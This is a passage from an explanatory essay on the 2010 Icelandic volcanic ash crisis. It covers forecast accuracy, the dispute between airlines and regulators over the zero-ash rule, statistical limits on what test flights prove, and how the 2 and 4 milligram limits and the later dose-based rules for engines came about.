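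After correcting for the tendency to show too little ash, Webster and colleagues still found a typical error of a factor of four or five. By May, the Met Office's charts had boundaries at 0.2, 2 and 4 milligrams. A forecast with errors that large can distinguish 0.2 from 4 fairly well but can't reliably distinguish 2 from 4.

### Ash in the wrong place, and the wrong amount of ash

A forecast can have the right amount of ash and still give the wrong concentration at every point where someone measures it. On 15–16 April a narrow tendril of ash lay over Britain, drifting mostly along its length and only slowly sideways. NAME put it slightly out of position. Dacre and other scientists compared the model with ground lidars and found a large error in when the ash arrived overhead, because the tendril took a long time to drift sideways even a short distance. Someone looking only at the concentration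 above Exeter at a given hour could have concluded that the model had the wrong amount of ash.

To see how much of the disagreement came from errors in position, Webster and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if a suitable value appeared within two boxes, or about 80 kilometres, in each horizontal direction. Agreement rose from 24% to 43%. With the thinner layers, and one layer up or down also allowed, it rose from 23% to 67%. Some of this gain occurred because the test was easier, since a match in any of 75 boxes counted in the thin-layer version. Still, the gain is consistent with Dacre's estimate that models place ash to within about 100 kilometres horizontally and its peak to within about 1 kilometre vertically.

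A buffer zone around the forecast cloud can allow for ash outside the predicted area, but it helps much less if the forecast concentration is five times too high or too low throughout the cloud. In that case, forecasters need a better estimate of how much ash left the volcano.

An error in plume height can affect both how much ash the model predicts and where it predicts the ash will go. After the eruption, scientists rechecked the radar data, pilots' reports and coastguard observations and revised the record of plume heights. One small revision moved the plume's maximum height on 13 May a few hours earlier. When Webster and colleagues re-ran the model with the revised heights, predicted concentrations for the next day over northern England and north of Scotland rose by a factor of up to 50. At one point where the aircraft's lidar had measured 0.92 milligrams, the model's prediction rose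 from 0.04 to 1.04. A higher plume means more ash, and here it also put ash into a different wind, which carried it farther south.

The revised heights improved the forecasts on average, but no individual forecast could be relied on. For Chilbolton in southern England on 16 April, instruments on the ground measured 0.68 milligrams, while the model gave 1.5 with the original heights and 0.11 with the revised ones.

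### Correcting the source from satellites

Scientists can also use satellites to estimate emissions, rather than relying on the plume height alone. From infrared images, they calculate how much ash lies in the column of air beneath the satellite. To work back to the emissions, they divide the eruption into short periods and narrow bands of height, and use a dispersion model to calculate where ash from each period and band would have ended up. A computer then finds the combination of emissions that best matches the satellite images while staying fairly close to a first estimate based on the plume. Kristiansen, Stohl and colleagues did this for Eyjafjallajökull in *Performance assessment of a volcanic ash transport model mini-ensemble* (2012). Their version with NAME used three-hour periods and 650-metre bands.

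This also avoids the need to estimate the fine-ash fraction, because the satellite detects only ash that stayed in the air after the fallout near the volcano. Webster and colleagues tested the corrected source against the same 168 measurements. The table shows the percentage that agreed with the model within a factor of two, and the percentage that agreed with the allowance for position.

| Source estimate | Deep layers, strict | Deep layers, position allowed for | Thin layers, strict | Thin layers, position allowed for |
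|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plume heights as reported in 2010 | 24% | 43% | 23% | 67% |
| Plume heights as revised later | 33% | 61% | 30% | 75% |
| Source corrected from satellites | 44% | 66% | 35% | 70% |

The satellite correction clearly helps on the strict test. With the allowance for position, it does about as well as the simple method with revised heights. But nobody had the revised heights during the eruption, whereas forecasters can use satellite images as they arrive. In this test, though, Webster and colleagues used all the images, including later ones. The correction also adjusts to each volcano, so forecasters don't have to retune the model by hand.

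They had to do that in May 2011, when another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted. Radar showed a plume up to 20 kilometres high, and the model predicted that ash would spread both north and south. Satellites showed that the northern part of the cloud was mostly sulphur dioxide. Most of the ash had left the volcano below 4 kilometres, and the radar could not distinguish it from the gas-rich plume above.

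Satellite measurements are incomplete too, because ordinary cloud can hide the ash and the instruments used for Eyjafjallajökull detected only grains between about 3 and 28 micrometres. Scientists had to extrapolate to other sizes. Even after the eruption, Schumann and colleagues could only estimate that it had sent about 10 million tonnes of ash over long distances, with a possible range of 2.5 to 50 million.

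### Ensembles, and the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Meteorologists can run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ in some uncertain input. If the runs agree on where the ash will go, forecasters can be more confident about the weather, and if the runs differ, an airline can see which routes are doubtful.

ICAO has required the London centre to issue forecasts of this kind since 27 November 2025, according to the Met Office's *Clearing the air*. Seven of the other centres were due to follow a year later. The rule is in an amendment to ICAO's standards for weather services (VAAC London, 2025). The forecasts divide the atmosphere into 5,000-foot layers up to 60,000 feet. They cover the next 24 hours in three-hour steps, and the centre updates them every six hours while there is significant ash in the air. The Met Office's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash (QVA) Forecasts* says that forecasters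 now combine NAME with satellite, lidar and other observations to refine the result.

For each layer, the centre publishes an expected concentration and the probability that the ash will exceed 0.2, 2, 5 or 10 milligrams per cubic metre. The probabilities come from 18 versions of the weather forecast. If nine of them lead to more than 2 milligrams per cubic metre at a given location, the chart shows a 50% probability of exceeding that level there.

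A 100% probability means, by the Met Office's definition, that every weather scenario leads to a concentration above the threshold. It can still be wrong if all the runs share the same error about the ash. Suppose the forecasters assume five times too much fine ash in all 18 runs, and the true concentration is 1 milligram. Every run could then show about 5 milligrams, and the chart would give a 100% probability of exceeding 2. An ensemble would also have to vary the plume height, the emission rate and the fine-ash fraction to account for such errors. According to the slides on the 2010 eruption, the source data are the largest source of error.

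Comparing different dispersion models has a similar weakness. On 20 April 2010 the Met Office said its results had been consistent with those of the Canadian and French centres since the eruption began. This consistency gave some reassurance about how NAME moved ash, but models that start from the same wrong plume height can produce closely matching results that are all wrong.

The area above the lowest new threshold, 0.2 milligrams, matches the area that the centre draws on its traditional advisories, according to the Met Office's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Charts*. The edge of the ash mapped in April 2010 was also at about this concentration. The Met Office refers airlines to the official notices that each country issues to pilots to find out whether they may fly, because the charts don't show this.

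## Were the airlines right that the closure rested on theory rather than fact?

The airlines were right that the zero-ash rule rested on theory, but mostly wrong to say the same of the forecast. Nobody had shown that thin ash endangers an airliner when the authorities closed airspace wherever any ash was forecast. The ash over Europe was roughly where the forecast had put it. The airlines' test flights prove little about whether it was safe to fly through, because hardly anyone measured how much ash the planes encountered.

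### The airlines' complaint

On Monday 19 April, the fifth day of the closure, IATA accused European governments of acting with "no risk assessment, no consultation, no coordination, and no leadership". It objected to closing airspace based on "theoretical modeling" and to leaving the decision to air traffic control companies, which had announced that they would not provide service. IATA's director general, Giovanni Bisignani, pointed out that the eruption of Mount St Helens in 1980 had not caused large-scale disruption, because the United States had weighed the risk before closing any airspace.

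IATA wanted governments to reopen at least some corridors, with precautions such as flying by day and inspecting engines more often with a borescope, a camera on a thin tube. Daylight flying had something to be said for it. The scientists on the German research aircraft, Schumann and colleagues, could often see ash as a faint dark layer when they looked at it on a slant, even at concentrations below 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre. (They also had a lidar to tell them where to look.)

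Individual airlines were blunter. A Lufthansa spokesman told FlightGlobal, "Everyone's basing decisions on estimates from computer simulations." Joachim Hunold, the head of Air Berlin, was amazed that test flights by his company and Lufthansa had not influenced the authorities at all. The Dutch pilots' union thought there was too little ash to be dangerous.

Other critics attacked the model directly. The Hindu reported claims that satellite pictures did not match the Met Office's simulated cloud, and that the model tended to exaggerate the cloud's size. Matthias Ruete, the European Commission's top transport official, complained that the model ran on mathematical projections and that nobody knew what density of ash would affect an engine. Better measurements of the cloud could have corrected a bad projection, but they would not have shown how much ash an engine could withstand.

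spiked's *This shutdown is about more than volcanic ash* (2010) accused the authorities of worst-case thinking: a fear that ash *could* stop engines had turned into a conclusion that it *would*. Risk assessment, by contrast, tries to calculate how probable each outcome is. That is a fair criticism of a zero limit. But to calculate the probability of engine failure, an assessor has to know how engines respond to a given dose of ash, and the airlines couldn't supply that either. Craig Underwood of Surrey University told The Engineer that there was no known safe level, and that it was "all about the level of risk you want to take".

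### The regulators' defence

Andrew Haines, chief executive of the CAA, replied to the critics in a statement carried in CAPA's *Latest statement from CAA Chief Executive* (2010). He said the CAA had to get the manufacturers to agree on what their engines could tolerate before it loosened the guidance, and could not just make up a looser rule because the existing one looked a bit restrictive. According to Haines, this often takes years, and the CAA did it in 96 hours. British airspace reopened within five hours of the manufacturers' agreement. In response to the comparison with Mount St Helens, he said Europe had no clear routes left around the ash.

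Haines in effect blamed the delay on the lack of a tolerance limit, and the order of events supports him. His statement is less convincing as a defence of the old rule. A few weeks later, the CAA conceded that the rule had no hard science behind it.

Brannigan (2010), an academic at the University of Maryland's engineering school whom the closure had stranded in Frankfurt, thought the regulators had been right in the first place. In *Alice's Adventures in Volcano Land*, he argued that they had followed well-established, widely published protocols for a familiar hazard. He said the shutdown then became an "unequal political contest" between airline money and regulatory science, in which the airlines blamed the regulators for bringing bad news and nervous governments gave in to bullying executives.

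Haines denied that airlines had pushed the CAA into anything. The airlines' protests and the CAA's technical meetings peaked over the same few days, so the timing can't show whether he was right. Brannigan is surely right that an airline's losses don't make ash any safer. But the protocol, though well established, did not rest on any measurement of what is dangerous.

ICAO's own manual on volcanic ash supports the airlines' claim. *The European Volcanic Ash Crisis* (Alemanno, 2010) quotes the manual's statement that there are "no agreed values of ash concentration" that constitute a hazard to jets, which the manual gives as the reason for avoiding all ash. Regulators who cited the manual in their defence were therefore relying on a rule adopted because nobody knew what concentration was dangerous.

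Alemanno, a scholar of EU law, also explains why a regulator who doubted the rule might have kept applying it. He writes that no EU state could depart from ICAO's guidelines on its own and take the first step towards changing them. This constraint seems to have been as much political as legal, since each state controlled its own airspace. At the height of the closure, on 17 and 18 April, 17 EU states had closed their airspace completely and two had closed part of theirs. That weekend the European Commission proposed a common approach.

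*The European Regulatory Response to the Volcanic Ash Crisis* (2010), a longer article by Alemanno, asks whether regulators managed the perceived risk rather than the actual one. Nobody can answer that without knowing the actual risk. Alemanno credits ICAO's guidelines with preventing accidents, but this is hard to establish, because there were no accidents, and if the ash was too thin to stop an engine, there would have been none without the guidelines either.

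### How much ash was there?

The most alarming evidence in the first week came from the Finnish air force's F-18s, which had flown hours before the airspace restrictions began. Inspectors examined one aircraft's engines with a borescope and saw melted ash. The air force published the pictures and warned that even short flights could cause "substantial damage", FlightGlobal reported.

The Finnish Air Force's later findings were much milder. By 26 April, engineers had removed and closely examined an engine. They found contaminants on the inner surfaces but no significant damage, according to DefenceTalk's *Finnish Air Force Reports on the Effects of Ash on F-18 Engines* (2010). The air force still replaced the affected parts for safety.

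A Western diplomat said that inspectors had found glass-like deposits in the engine of a Belgian F-16 after a patrol, according to a news agency report in the Atlantic Council's *NATO*. Together with the Finnish findings, this is good evidence that ash was getting into hot engines and sticking there. But nobody knows what concentration either aircraft flew through, so engineers can't use these cases to set a limit.

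In *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles*, Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues (2011) compared ash they gathered from the ground about 55 kilometres east of the crater on 15 April with ash that fell on 27 April, after glacial meltwater had stopped flowing into the crater. The meltwater had shattered the early magma into unusually fine grains. At least 20% of the early ash by mass was in grains smaller than 10 micrometres, compared with less than 2% of the later ash.

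The ash grains were harder than an aircraft's windows, aluminium or paint, and their edges were still sharp after two weeks of stirring in water. The glass in them began to soften at about 890 °C and was completely melted by 1,147 °C, below the temperature of the gas in an engine's hot section. Gislason and colleagues concluded that "concerns for air transport were well grounded".

The airlines were right as far as the nature of the ash goes. But a sample from a layer 2 millimetres thick on the ground in Iceland can't show how much ash was in the air over Frankfurt. Gislason and colleagues themselves recommend combining tests like theirs with estimates of the ash's mass, plume height and rate of dispersion, so that a model can predict the hazard to aircraft.

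Scientists did measure the ash concentration over Germany. Ground instruments at Leipzig and Munich recorded a maximum of 1.35 milligrams per cubic metre on 16–17 April. On Monday 19 April, with European airspace still largely closed, the German research aircraft flew near Leipzig, Stuttgart and Munich and measured peaks of about 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre. The methods differ, but the fall was about 27-fold, much larger than the error of about a factor of two that Schumann and colleagues estimated for the aircraft's figures.

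The airlines' case improved as the week went on. On Friday and Saturday, the densest ash measured over Germany was about two-thirds of the limit that the engine makers accepted the following Tuesday. By Monday it was about a fortieth. A closure that was reasonable on Friday could be needless by Monday, and a regulator needed measurements to know that.

### What an undamaged flight proves

KLM flew ten test flights that weekend, according to CAPA's *KLM successfully operates ten test flights* (2010). Most brought stranded aircraft back to Amsterdam from Düsseldorf, 185 kilometres away, and the Los Angeles Times' *European airlines test the ash cloud* reported that they carried only crew. Lufthansa moved ten jets from Munich to Frankfurt, and Air Berlin moved three within Germany. British Airways reported no engine damage from its tests, according to DW's *Ash cloud aftermath*. On the Monday,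 Airbus flew an A380 for more than three and a half hours, at up to 30,000 feet, and also flew an A340. Neither showed any irregularities, according to The Engineer's *Test aircraft fly through ash cloud*.

Many of these aircraft may have missed the ash. Most of Lufthansa's jets flew under visual flight rules, which kept them at or below 3 kilometres. On the Monday, the German research aircraft's lidar found ash layers over Germany between about 3.5 and 5.6 kilometres. If the ash was at similar heights over the weekend, most of the Lufthansa flights passed underneath it. DTiNews, a Vietnamese news site, reported that most of the airlines' test flights stayed below the heaviest ash and that KLM's missed the thick part of the cloud. But ash layers were found at heights from 1 to 7 kilometres during the eruption, so some of the low flights may have gone through ash without anyone knowing.

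One Lufthansa jet did climb to 8,000 metres. Suppose it crossed a layer like the one over Leipzig on the Monday, 1,700 metres deep, with 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre all the way through. If it climbed and descended at 10 metres per second, it spent about six minutes in the ash:

dose = 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 milligram-minutes per cubic metre

An hour at the new limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre gives a dose of 120, which is 400 times as much. Even at 1.35 milligrams, the highest concentration measured over Germany, the jet's dose would have been about 8.

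The research aircraft's engines provide better evidence, because the scientists on board knew what they had flown through. The aircraft spent about an hour in ash averaging roughly 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre, a dose of about 12 (concentration multiplied by minutes), and a few minutes on another day in ash of up to 0.8 milligrams per cubic metre. Its engines showed no damage.

Suppose, though, that all the airlines' test flights had met typical ash. Their safe return would still prove less than it seems to. If each flight has a probability p of suffering engine damage, and the flights are independent, the probability that n flights in a row escape damage is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest damage rate that is still compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

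(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 40 flights, a generous count of the airlines' tests, the rule gives 7.5%, and the exact formula gives 7.2%. Forty clean flights therefore can't rule out damage on one flight in 14. At Europe's normal 25,000 flights a day, that rate would mean damage on about 1,800 flights.

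This is an upper bound, and the true rate was surely far lower. But the tests could easily have missed a damage rate that no airline would accept. If one flight in a hundred suffered damage, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that all 40 aircraft came back unharmed. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, the airlines would have needed some 300,000 flights without damage.

The calculation also assumes that the test flights were independent of each other and similar to the flights that airlines wanted to resume. KLM's aircraft followed one another from Düsseldorf to Amsterdam through much the same air, so seven of those flights provide less evidence than seven independent ones. A short flight at low altitude is also weak evidence about the safety of a long flight at cruising height.

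A month later IATA had a much bigger sample. More than 200,000 flights had used airspace where the forecasts showed possible ash, and none had reported a significant amount. IATA said that inspections of the aircraft and engines supported this. For 200,000 flights, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 in 100,000 on the chance that a flight would report significant ash. This is strong evidence that much of the airspace in which the forecasts showed ash was safe to use, as the airlines had said in April. The flights provide much less evidence about what a significant amount of ash would do to an engine, because they didn't encounter one. The new limits also kept them out of the densest ash.

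Inspectors can also miss damage. In February 2000 a NASA DC-8 research aircraft accidentally flew through thin ash from Hekla, another Icelandic volcano. The crew saw nothing, but scientific instruments on board detected the ash. Grindle and Burcham's *Engine Damage to a NASA DC-8-72 Airplane From a High-Altitude Encounter* reports that performance checks in flight and a visual inspection afterwards revealed no damage. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should planes fly in Iceland volcano ash*, closer examination found so much damage that key parts might have begun to fail within another 100 hours of flying.

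Schumann and colleagues suspect that the damage may have had other causes. If so, the DC-8 is weaker evidence that thin ash is harmful than people thought in 2010. Whatever the cause, the visual inspection missed the damage.

### The forecast, the rule and the lack of preparation

The forecasts were fairly accurate about where the ash was. The satellite pictures are weak evidence against them because they could not show thin ash. The German research aircraft found ash in the regions where the forecasts had predicted it, sometimes at concentrations as low as 0.01 milligrams.

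The airlines had a stronger case about the amount of ash. On 9 May the authorities closed the airports and airspace at Munich and Stuttgart for six hours. The research aircraft found peaks near Munich that day of only about 0.02 milligrams, a hundredth of the new limit. A week later Germany considered closing its airspace again, and this time the aircraft's measurements supported forecasts of less than 2 milligrams. Schumann and colleagues concluded that no closure was needed. The model and the measurements worked best together here, although Bisignani had asked for decisions based on facts rather than models. The aircraft could sample only a few strips of sky, and the scientists used forecasts to decide where to send it.

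The zero-ash rule is harder to defend, and airlines were not its only critics. In *Distrusting Luck*, an editorial in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, Donoghue (2010) condemned the "failed procedures" that had left the decision to air traffic controllers. He wrote that the controllers, without facts to go on, had chosen what seemed to be excessive caution. He called ICAO's guidance flawed and wanted a standard for how dense ash must be to count as dangerous. Brannigan's explanation that money overrode safety doesn't account for this criticism, because the Foundation is independent and doesn't sell tickets. Still, once the ash had arrived, the only alternative to zero was a threshold that nobody had yet agreed to, so it was reasonable to keep the rule for a few days while the engine makers argued about one. Regulators had much less excuse for not having set a threshold before April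 2010.

The lack of preparation also explains why the authorities had so few measurements. Britain's specialist research aircraft was out of action when the ash arrived, and DW reports that the Met Office could not get a complete picture of the cloud until almost a week into the crisis. German scientists had to fit out their own aircraft in the days after the eruption began. Some of the earth scientists who had warned the government felt it had taken little notice, according to the Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010).

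The airlines share some of the blame, because scientists had asked them for a numerical limit too. Donoghue conceded that major investment against something so rare may be hard to justify. But IATA's members were the engine makers' customers, and they had flown under the zero-ash rule for decades without getting a numerical limit to replace it.

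## Where did the limits of 2 and 4 milligrams come from, and how have they changed?

The engine makers agreed to the limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre on 20 April 2010, after a few days' work and with very little data. Four weeks later the British and Irish authorities raised it to 4 for airlines that limited their time in the denser ash. Britain still uses both numbers, but responds to them differently. In 2010 the authorities closed airspace where the forecast exceeded the limit. Now an airline may fly there if its regulator has accepted its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operation is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

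| Date | Change | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2010 | Aircraft may fly in up to 2 milligrams, instead of avoiding all forecast ash | The number |
| 10–11 May 2010 | Britain drops the 60-nautical-mile buffer around denser ash | The safety margin |
| 18 May 2010 | The limit rises to 4 milligrams, with a time limit above 2 | The number and, in part, the unit |
| 2010–2011 | Airlines may enter denser ash with an accepted safety case | Who must show safety |
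| 2013–2015 | Makers of new aircraft and engine types must declare how ash affects them | Who must show safety |
| May 2017 | Rolls-Royce states its engines' tolerance as a dose | The unit |
| November 2025 | New international forecasts use 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 milligrams | The numbers |

### The boundary before 20 April

FlightGlobal reported that engine makers had tacitly accepted ash below 10⁻¹⁷ grams per cubic metre before the crisis, and that the CAA then "reduced" this to 10⁻¹⁶, which is ten times larger. Neither figure can be correct. An ash particle 10 micrometres across weighs a little over a billionth of a gram, so 10⁻¹⁷ grams per cubic metre would mean about eight particles in a cubic kilometre of air.

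The figures probably came from the dispersion model, which forecasters at first ran with a nominal amount of ash. Suppose they released one gram over six hours. To get a real concentration, they would have to multiply the output by the number of grams the volcano emitted in that time. At about 930 tonnes per second, the rate calculated earlier for 14 April, that is about 20 million tonnes, or 2 × 10¹³ grams:

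10⁻¹⁷ × 2 × 10¹³ = 0.0002 grams, or 0.2 milligrams, per cubic metre

10⁻¹⁶ × 2 × 10¹³ = 0.002 grams, or 2 milligrams, per cubic metre

The first result matches the edge of the ash on the old maps, and the second matches the limit that the engine makers accepted. The one-gram release is a guess, so the exact match may be partly luck. But the tenfold step between the two figures doesn't depend on that guess, and it also appears in Hendricks (2010), *ATA remarks by Vice President, Operations and Safety Tom Hendricks*. Speaking for the main US airlines, Hendricks put the first boundary at 1/10,000 of the concentration thought to cause catastrophic engine failure, and the boundary of 20 April at 1/1,000 of it. Both ratios imply that engines fail at about 2 grams per cubic metre.

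So the change on 20 April raised the limit roughly tenfold, from a boundary that nobody had chosen with engines in mind. The 0.2-milligram line later got a better justification. ICAO's *Summary of the Accomplishments of the International Volcanic Ash Task Force* (2012) gives 0.2 grams per square metre as the least ash that satellites can detect in a column of air. If the cloud is a kilometre thick, that is 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre. The standard error is large, at 0.15 grams per square metre, and a detection limit doesn't show how much ash an engine can tolerate.

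### What the makers had to go on

No engine maker had a test result showing how much ash was safe. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, confirmed that week that there were no certification specifications for volcanic ash. The Met Office's *Volcanic ash update* (2010), issued on 19 April, left it to the industry and its regulator to decide on a safe level.

Airbus said that it and the engine makers had analysed its own two test flights, the airlines' test flights, earlier encounters with ash, and experience of similar environments. AIN's *Volcanic ash imposing new layer of ops, mx concerns* reports that the CAA also cited teardowns of engines that had flown through ash. Few of the test flights had measured the ash they flew through, so they gave weak support for any particular number. The earlier encounters were more useful, but they mostly showed that very dense ash stops engines. There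 was hardly any data on the wide range of concentrations between that and the thin ash over Europe, and the makers chose a number near the bottom of that range.

The limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre is a thousandth of the concentration linked to engine failure, but the safety margin shrinks with time spent in the ash because the dose accumulates. KLM 867's engines failed about a minute after the crew applied full power to climb out of the ash. If an engine fails after a minute at 2 grams per cubic metre, it would take in the same dose after 1,000 minutes at 2 milligrams. That is about 17 hours, which an airliner could fly in a couple of days. The comparison is crude, since ash that arrives slowly tends to leave less deposit, but it helps to explain why the new rules required an inspection before and after every flight.

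The 2-milligram limit may also have appealed because it seemed to fit existing practice. Pilots already avoided visible ash, and Clarkson (2017), in *Volcanic Ash and Aviation*, recalls that people in 2010 assumed ash became visible at about 2 milligrams. A year later, an ICAO scientific group found that ash could become visible anywhere from about 0.01 to 10 milligrams, even in good light. Clarkson says the urgency of 2010 forced the industry to use such concepts before it understood them, and a chart in his *Jet Engines and Volcanic Ash* (2024) labels the 2-milligram line "A number agreed in 2010".

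The manufacturer Pratt & Whitney Canada told AIN that it still did not recommend operating where ash was present, and Bombardier, which makes business jets, said much the same. AIN credits British Airways with ending the closure, because it sent 26 aircraft towards Britain while the airspace was still shut. The CAA attributes the reopening to the new guidance. Pressure from British Airways might explain why the decision came on Tuesday evening, but not why the limit was 2 milligrams rather than 1 or 5.

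### The buffer and the second limit

Under the new rules, airspace with more than 2 milligrams of ash stayed closed. Airlines could fly with extra precautions and inspections between 0.2 and 2 milligrams, and normally below 0.2. Eurocontrol's buffer of 60 nautical miles around the closed area was about as wide as the typical error in where a model places the ash.

If the dense ash formed a circle 200 nautical miles across, the buffer would make the closed area about 2.6 times as large. Over the weekend of 8–9 May, a large no-fly zone west of Ireland disrupted transatlantic flights. On 10 May the CAA decided that the buffer was unnecessary, and AIN dates its removal to 11 May.

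In the briefing that Stephen released, the CAA based this decision on flights around the ash, which had led to no reports of damage to engines or airframes. But those flights had kept at least 60 miles from the densest forecast ash, so they provided little evidence about the safety of the strip that the CAA was about to open. Measurements of the ash would have been better evidence, and the CAA did have two more weeks of data by then.

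By 18 May the authorities had added the 4-milligram limit. The magazine Flight International reported that the CAA had worked out the new figures with aircraft and engine makers and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Airspace above 4 milligrams was now the no-fly zone. Airspace between 2 and 4 milligrams was a "time-limited zone", where each airline had to agree with the manufacturers how long its aircraft could stay. This was the first of the limits to take account of time as well as concentration.

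It isn't clear what new evidence about engines justified the doubling. The CAA had a month of uneventful flights, but the old limit had kept those flights out of areas where ash was forecast to exceed 2 milligrams. A Dornier had been sampling the cloud, but AIN reports that Honeywell only began taking apart its engines on 18 May, too late for the results to inform the change. The forecasts also couldn't reliably distinguish 2 milligrams from 4.

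The limits also affected aircraft that stayed out of the ash. An aircraft above a no-fly zone might lose an engine and drift down into it, or lose cabin pressure and have to descend. The CAA therefore told airlines to plan for the zone as they would for a mountain range. With one engine out, an aircraft had to be able to clear the top of the zone by 2,000 feet in the cruise.

### From no-fly zones to safety cases

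American airlines thought Europe had the wrong people deciding whether planes could fly. Hendricks explained that airlines in the United States treat an eruption like a major weather event, and that each one manages the risk under its regulator's supervision. He also quoted a major transatlantic airline, which complained that the European authorities had closed airspace without letting airlines contribute to the decision.

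Europe moved a long way towards the American approach over the next year. According to the CAA's October briefing, *Volcanic Ash* (2010), most major British airlines already had safety cases for flying in 2 to 4 milligrams. The CAA did not expect engine makers to raise their tolerance much further in the short to medium term. If that tolerance stayed the same, the remaining way to open more airspace was to let airlines show that they could fly safely above it.

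On 24 May 2011, EASA published the fourth revision of its advice, EASA's *Flight in Airspace with contamination of Volcanic Ash* (2011). It renamed the zones:

- Low contamination is more than 0.2 and up to 2 milligrams per cubic metre.
- Medium contamination is more than 2 but less than 4.
- High contamination is 4 or more.

The change of name mattered because "no-fly zone" combined an estimate of the ash with a decision about what to do, while "high contamination" describes only the ash. An airline could now fly in medium or high contamination if its national regulator accepted a safety case. The case had to include a risk assessment for each aircraft type, supporting data from the aircraft and engine makers, and any extra inspections the makers thought necessary. The airline also had to brief its pilots, carry fuel for a diversion and avoid visible ash.

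EASA also gave regulators the option of sending reconnaissance flights into areas of medium contamination. If these showed that flying was safe, regulators could reclassify the area as low contamination and open it to everyone. This lets regulators use measurements to correct the forecast during an eruption.

ICAO's task force took the idea further. In 2012 it published a manual on managing the risks of flying near ash, and it concluded that states should not declare danger areas for ash except close to an erupting volcano. States kept the right to close their airspace in exceptional circumstances. Later guidance (ICAO, 2021) advises that an airline "should not be prevented" from flying in areas where ash is forecast once it has shown it can do so safely. Under ICAO's early draft, the airline's home regulator would make that judgement for every country on the route, which would avoid the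 patchwork of decisions seen in April 2010.

An airline that writes a safety case relies on the same forecasts and manufacturers' data as a regulator would, so the safety case adds no new knowledge about engines. But the airline has to ask for the data before an eruption, when there is time to argue about it, and it has a commercial reason to do so.

### Grímsvötn, May 2011

The first test came when Grímsvötn erupted on 21 May 2011. EASA revised its advice twice, on 23 and 24 May, while the ash was crossing northern Europe. According to Eurocontrol figures in the CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace*, airlines cancelled 900 of the 90,000 flights due in Europe between 23 and 25 May, or 1%. In April 2010 they cancelled about half of all flights over eight days.

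The new rules seem to have helped, because airlines with safety cases could fly where the April 2010 rule would have stopped everyone. But they don't account for the whole difference, since Grímsvötn's ash was coarser than Eyjafjallajökull's and affected Europe for only a few days. The number of grounded flights is also uncertain, with some news reports putting it at more than 1,600 on 24 May alone.

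Countries still behaved differently. IATA listed Britain, Ireland, France, the Netherlands and Norway among the states that accepted airlines' own risk assessments, and said it was still working with EASA to get the others to do the same. Germany closed the airports at Bremen, Hamburg and Berlin for part of 25 May. IATA was pleased with the coordination but pointed out that no state was formally obliged to follow the common approach.

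The sharpest argument was about a flight Ryanair made over Scotland on 24 May. Ryanair said the aircraft had passed through a forecast high-ash zone and come back with no trace of ash. The CAA replied that the aircraft had never entered the zone. Even if it had, a clean aircraft would prove as little as the test flights of April 2010 unless an instrument had measured the ash along its route. The CAA's test aircraft was unavailable that week, and Bisignani, IATA's director general, wrote to the transport secretary to complain.

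### Trying to do without a number

By 2012, according to Clarkson, engine makers wanted to replace the concentrations they had agreed to with a rule of avoiding ash that was visible or "discernible". ICAO's task force stopped its work on modelled concentrations that year, partly because it judged the forecasts uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction. If a forecast of 2 milligrams was off by a factor of ten, the actual concentration could be as low as 0.2 or as high as 20.

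Visibility was no easier to apply. Cloud and darkness can both hide ash, and an airline planning a flight can't know what the crew will be able to see. In 2013 ICAO defined discernible ash as ash detected by agreed instruments or by its effects on an aircraft, such as those the crew notices from the flight deck. Clarkson calls this second test a "Catch 22", because a crew that notices the effects is already in the cloud it needed to avoid. He recommends relying on satellites, which work at night and can find ash thousands of kilometres ahead.

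In 2018 ICAO and the forecasting centres decided to return to concentrations. By then the forecasts had improved, and engineers had worked out a better way to use them.

### The case for dose

EASA's new certification rules required manufacturers to state how much ash their products could tolerate, starting with aircraft makers in 2013 and engine makers in 2015. EASA said it wanted the data at certification rather than after an eruption, because airlines can avoid disruption only if they already have their approvals when an eruption begins. It set no minimum tolerance, so a manufacturer may declare any figure it can support.

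Rolls-Royce agreed its figure in May 2016 and issued it a year later, for existing engines as well as new ones. It used both of the methods that Clarkson and Simpson describe for arriving at such a figure. Engineers can look for patterns in past exposures and infer a level at which the outcome for engines has been acceptable or better, or they can build a simple mathematical model of the engine. Rolls-Royce's model calculates how long the compressor can run before the airflow reverses, assuming the worst type of ash and the worst operating conditions. The engineers checked it against 25 exposures: ten encounters in flight, six engine tests by the American company Calspan, five points from the NASA and US Air Force test, and four cases of sand or dust.

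They concluded that a dose (concentration multiplied by time) of 14.4 gram-seconds per cubic metre should not significantly reduce safety margins. An engine reaches that dose after an hour at 4 milligrams or two hours at 2:

0.004 grams × 3,600 seconds = 14.4

0.002 grams × 7,200 seconds = 14.4

At 0.4 milligrams, reaching the dose limit would take ten hours. Rolls-Royce applies the rule only between 0.2 and 4 milligrams, the same range as the low and medium bands of 2010–2011. It considers the effect on safety negligible below 0.2 milligrams and gives no assurance above 4, even for small doses.

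The NASA test suggests that the Rolls-Royce figure is cautious. The engine ran for seven hours at 1 milligram and nearly seven at 10, a total dose of about 275, or 19 times the Rolls-Royce figure. It was still running at the end, though with measurable damage. But Rolls-Royce had to allow for worse engines and worse ash than NASA used.

Dose is a better measure than concentration only within a limited range, so there is good reason not to extend the rule to much denser ash. Hendricks' ratios imply a failure level of 2 grams per cubic metre, and a minute at that level is a dose of only 120 gram-seconds per cubic metre. If the estimates are roughly right, KLM 867's engines failed at less than half the dose that NASA's engine survived.

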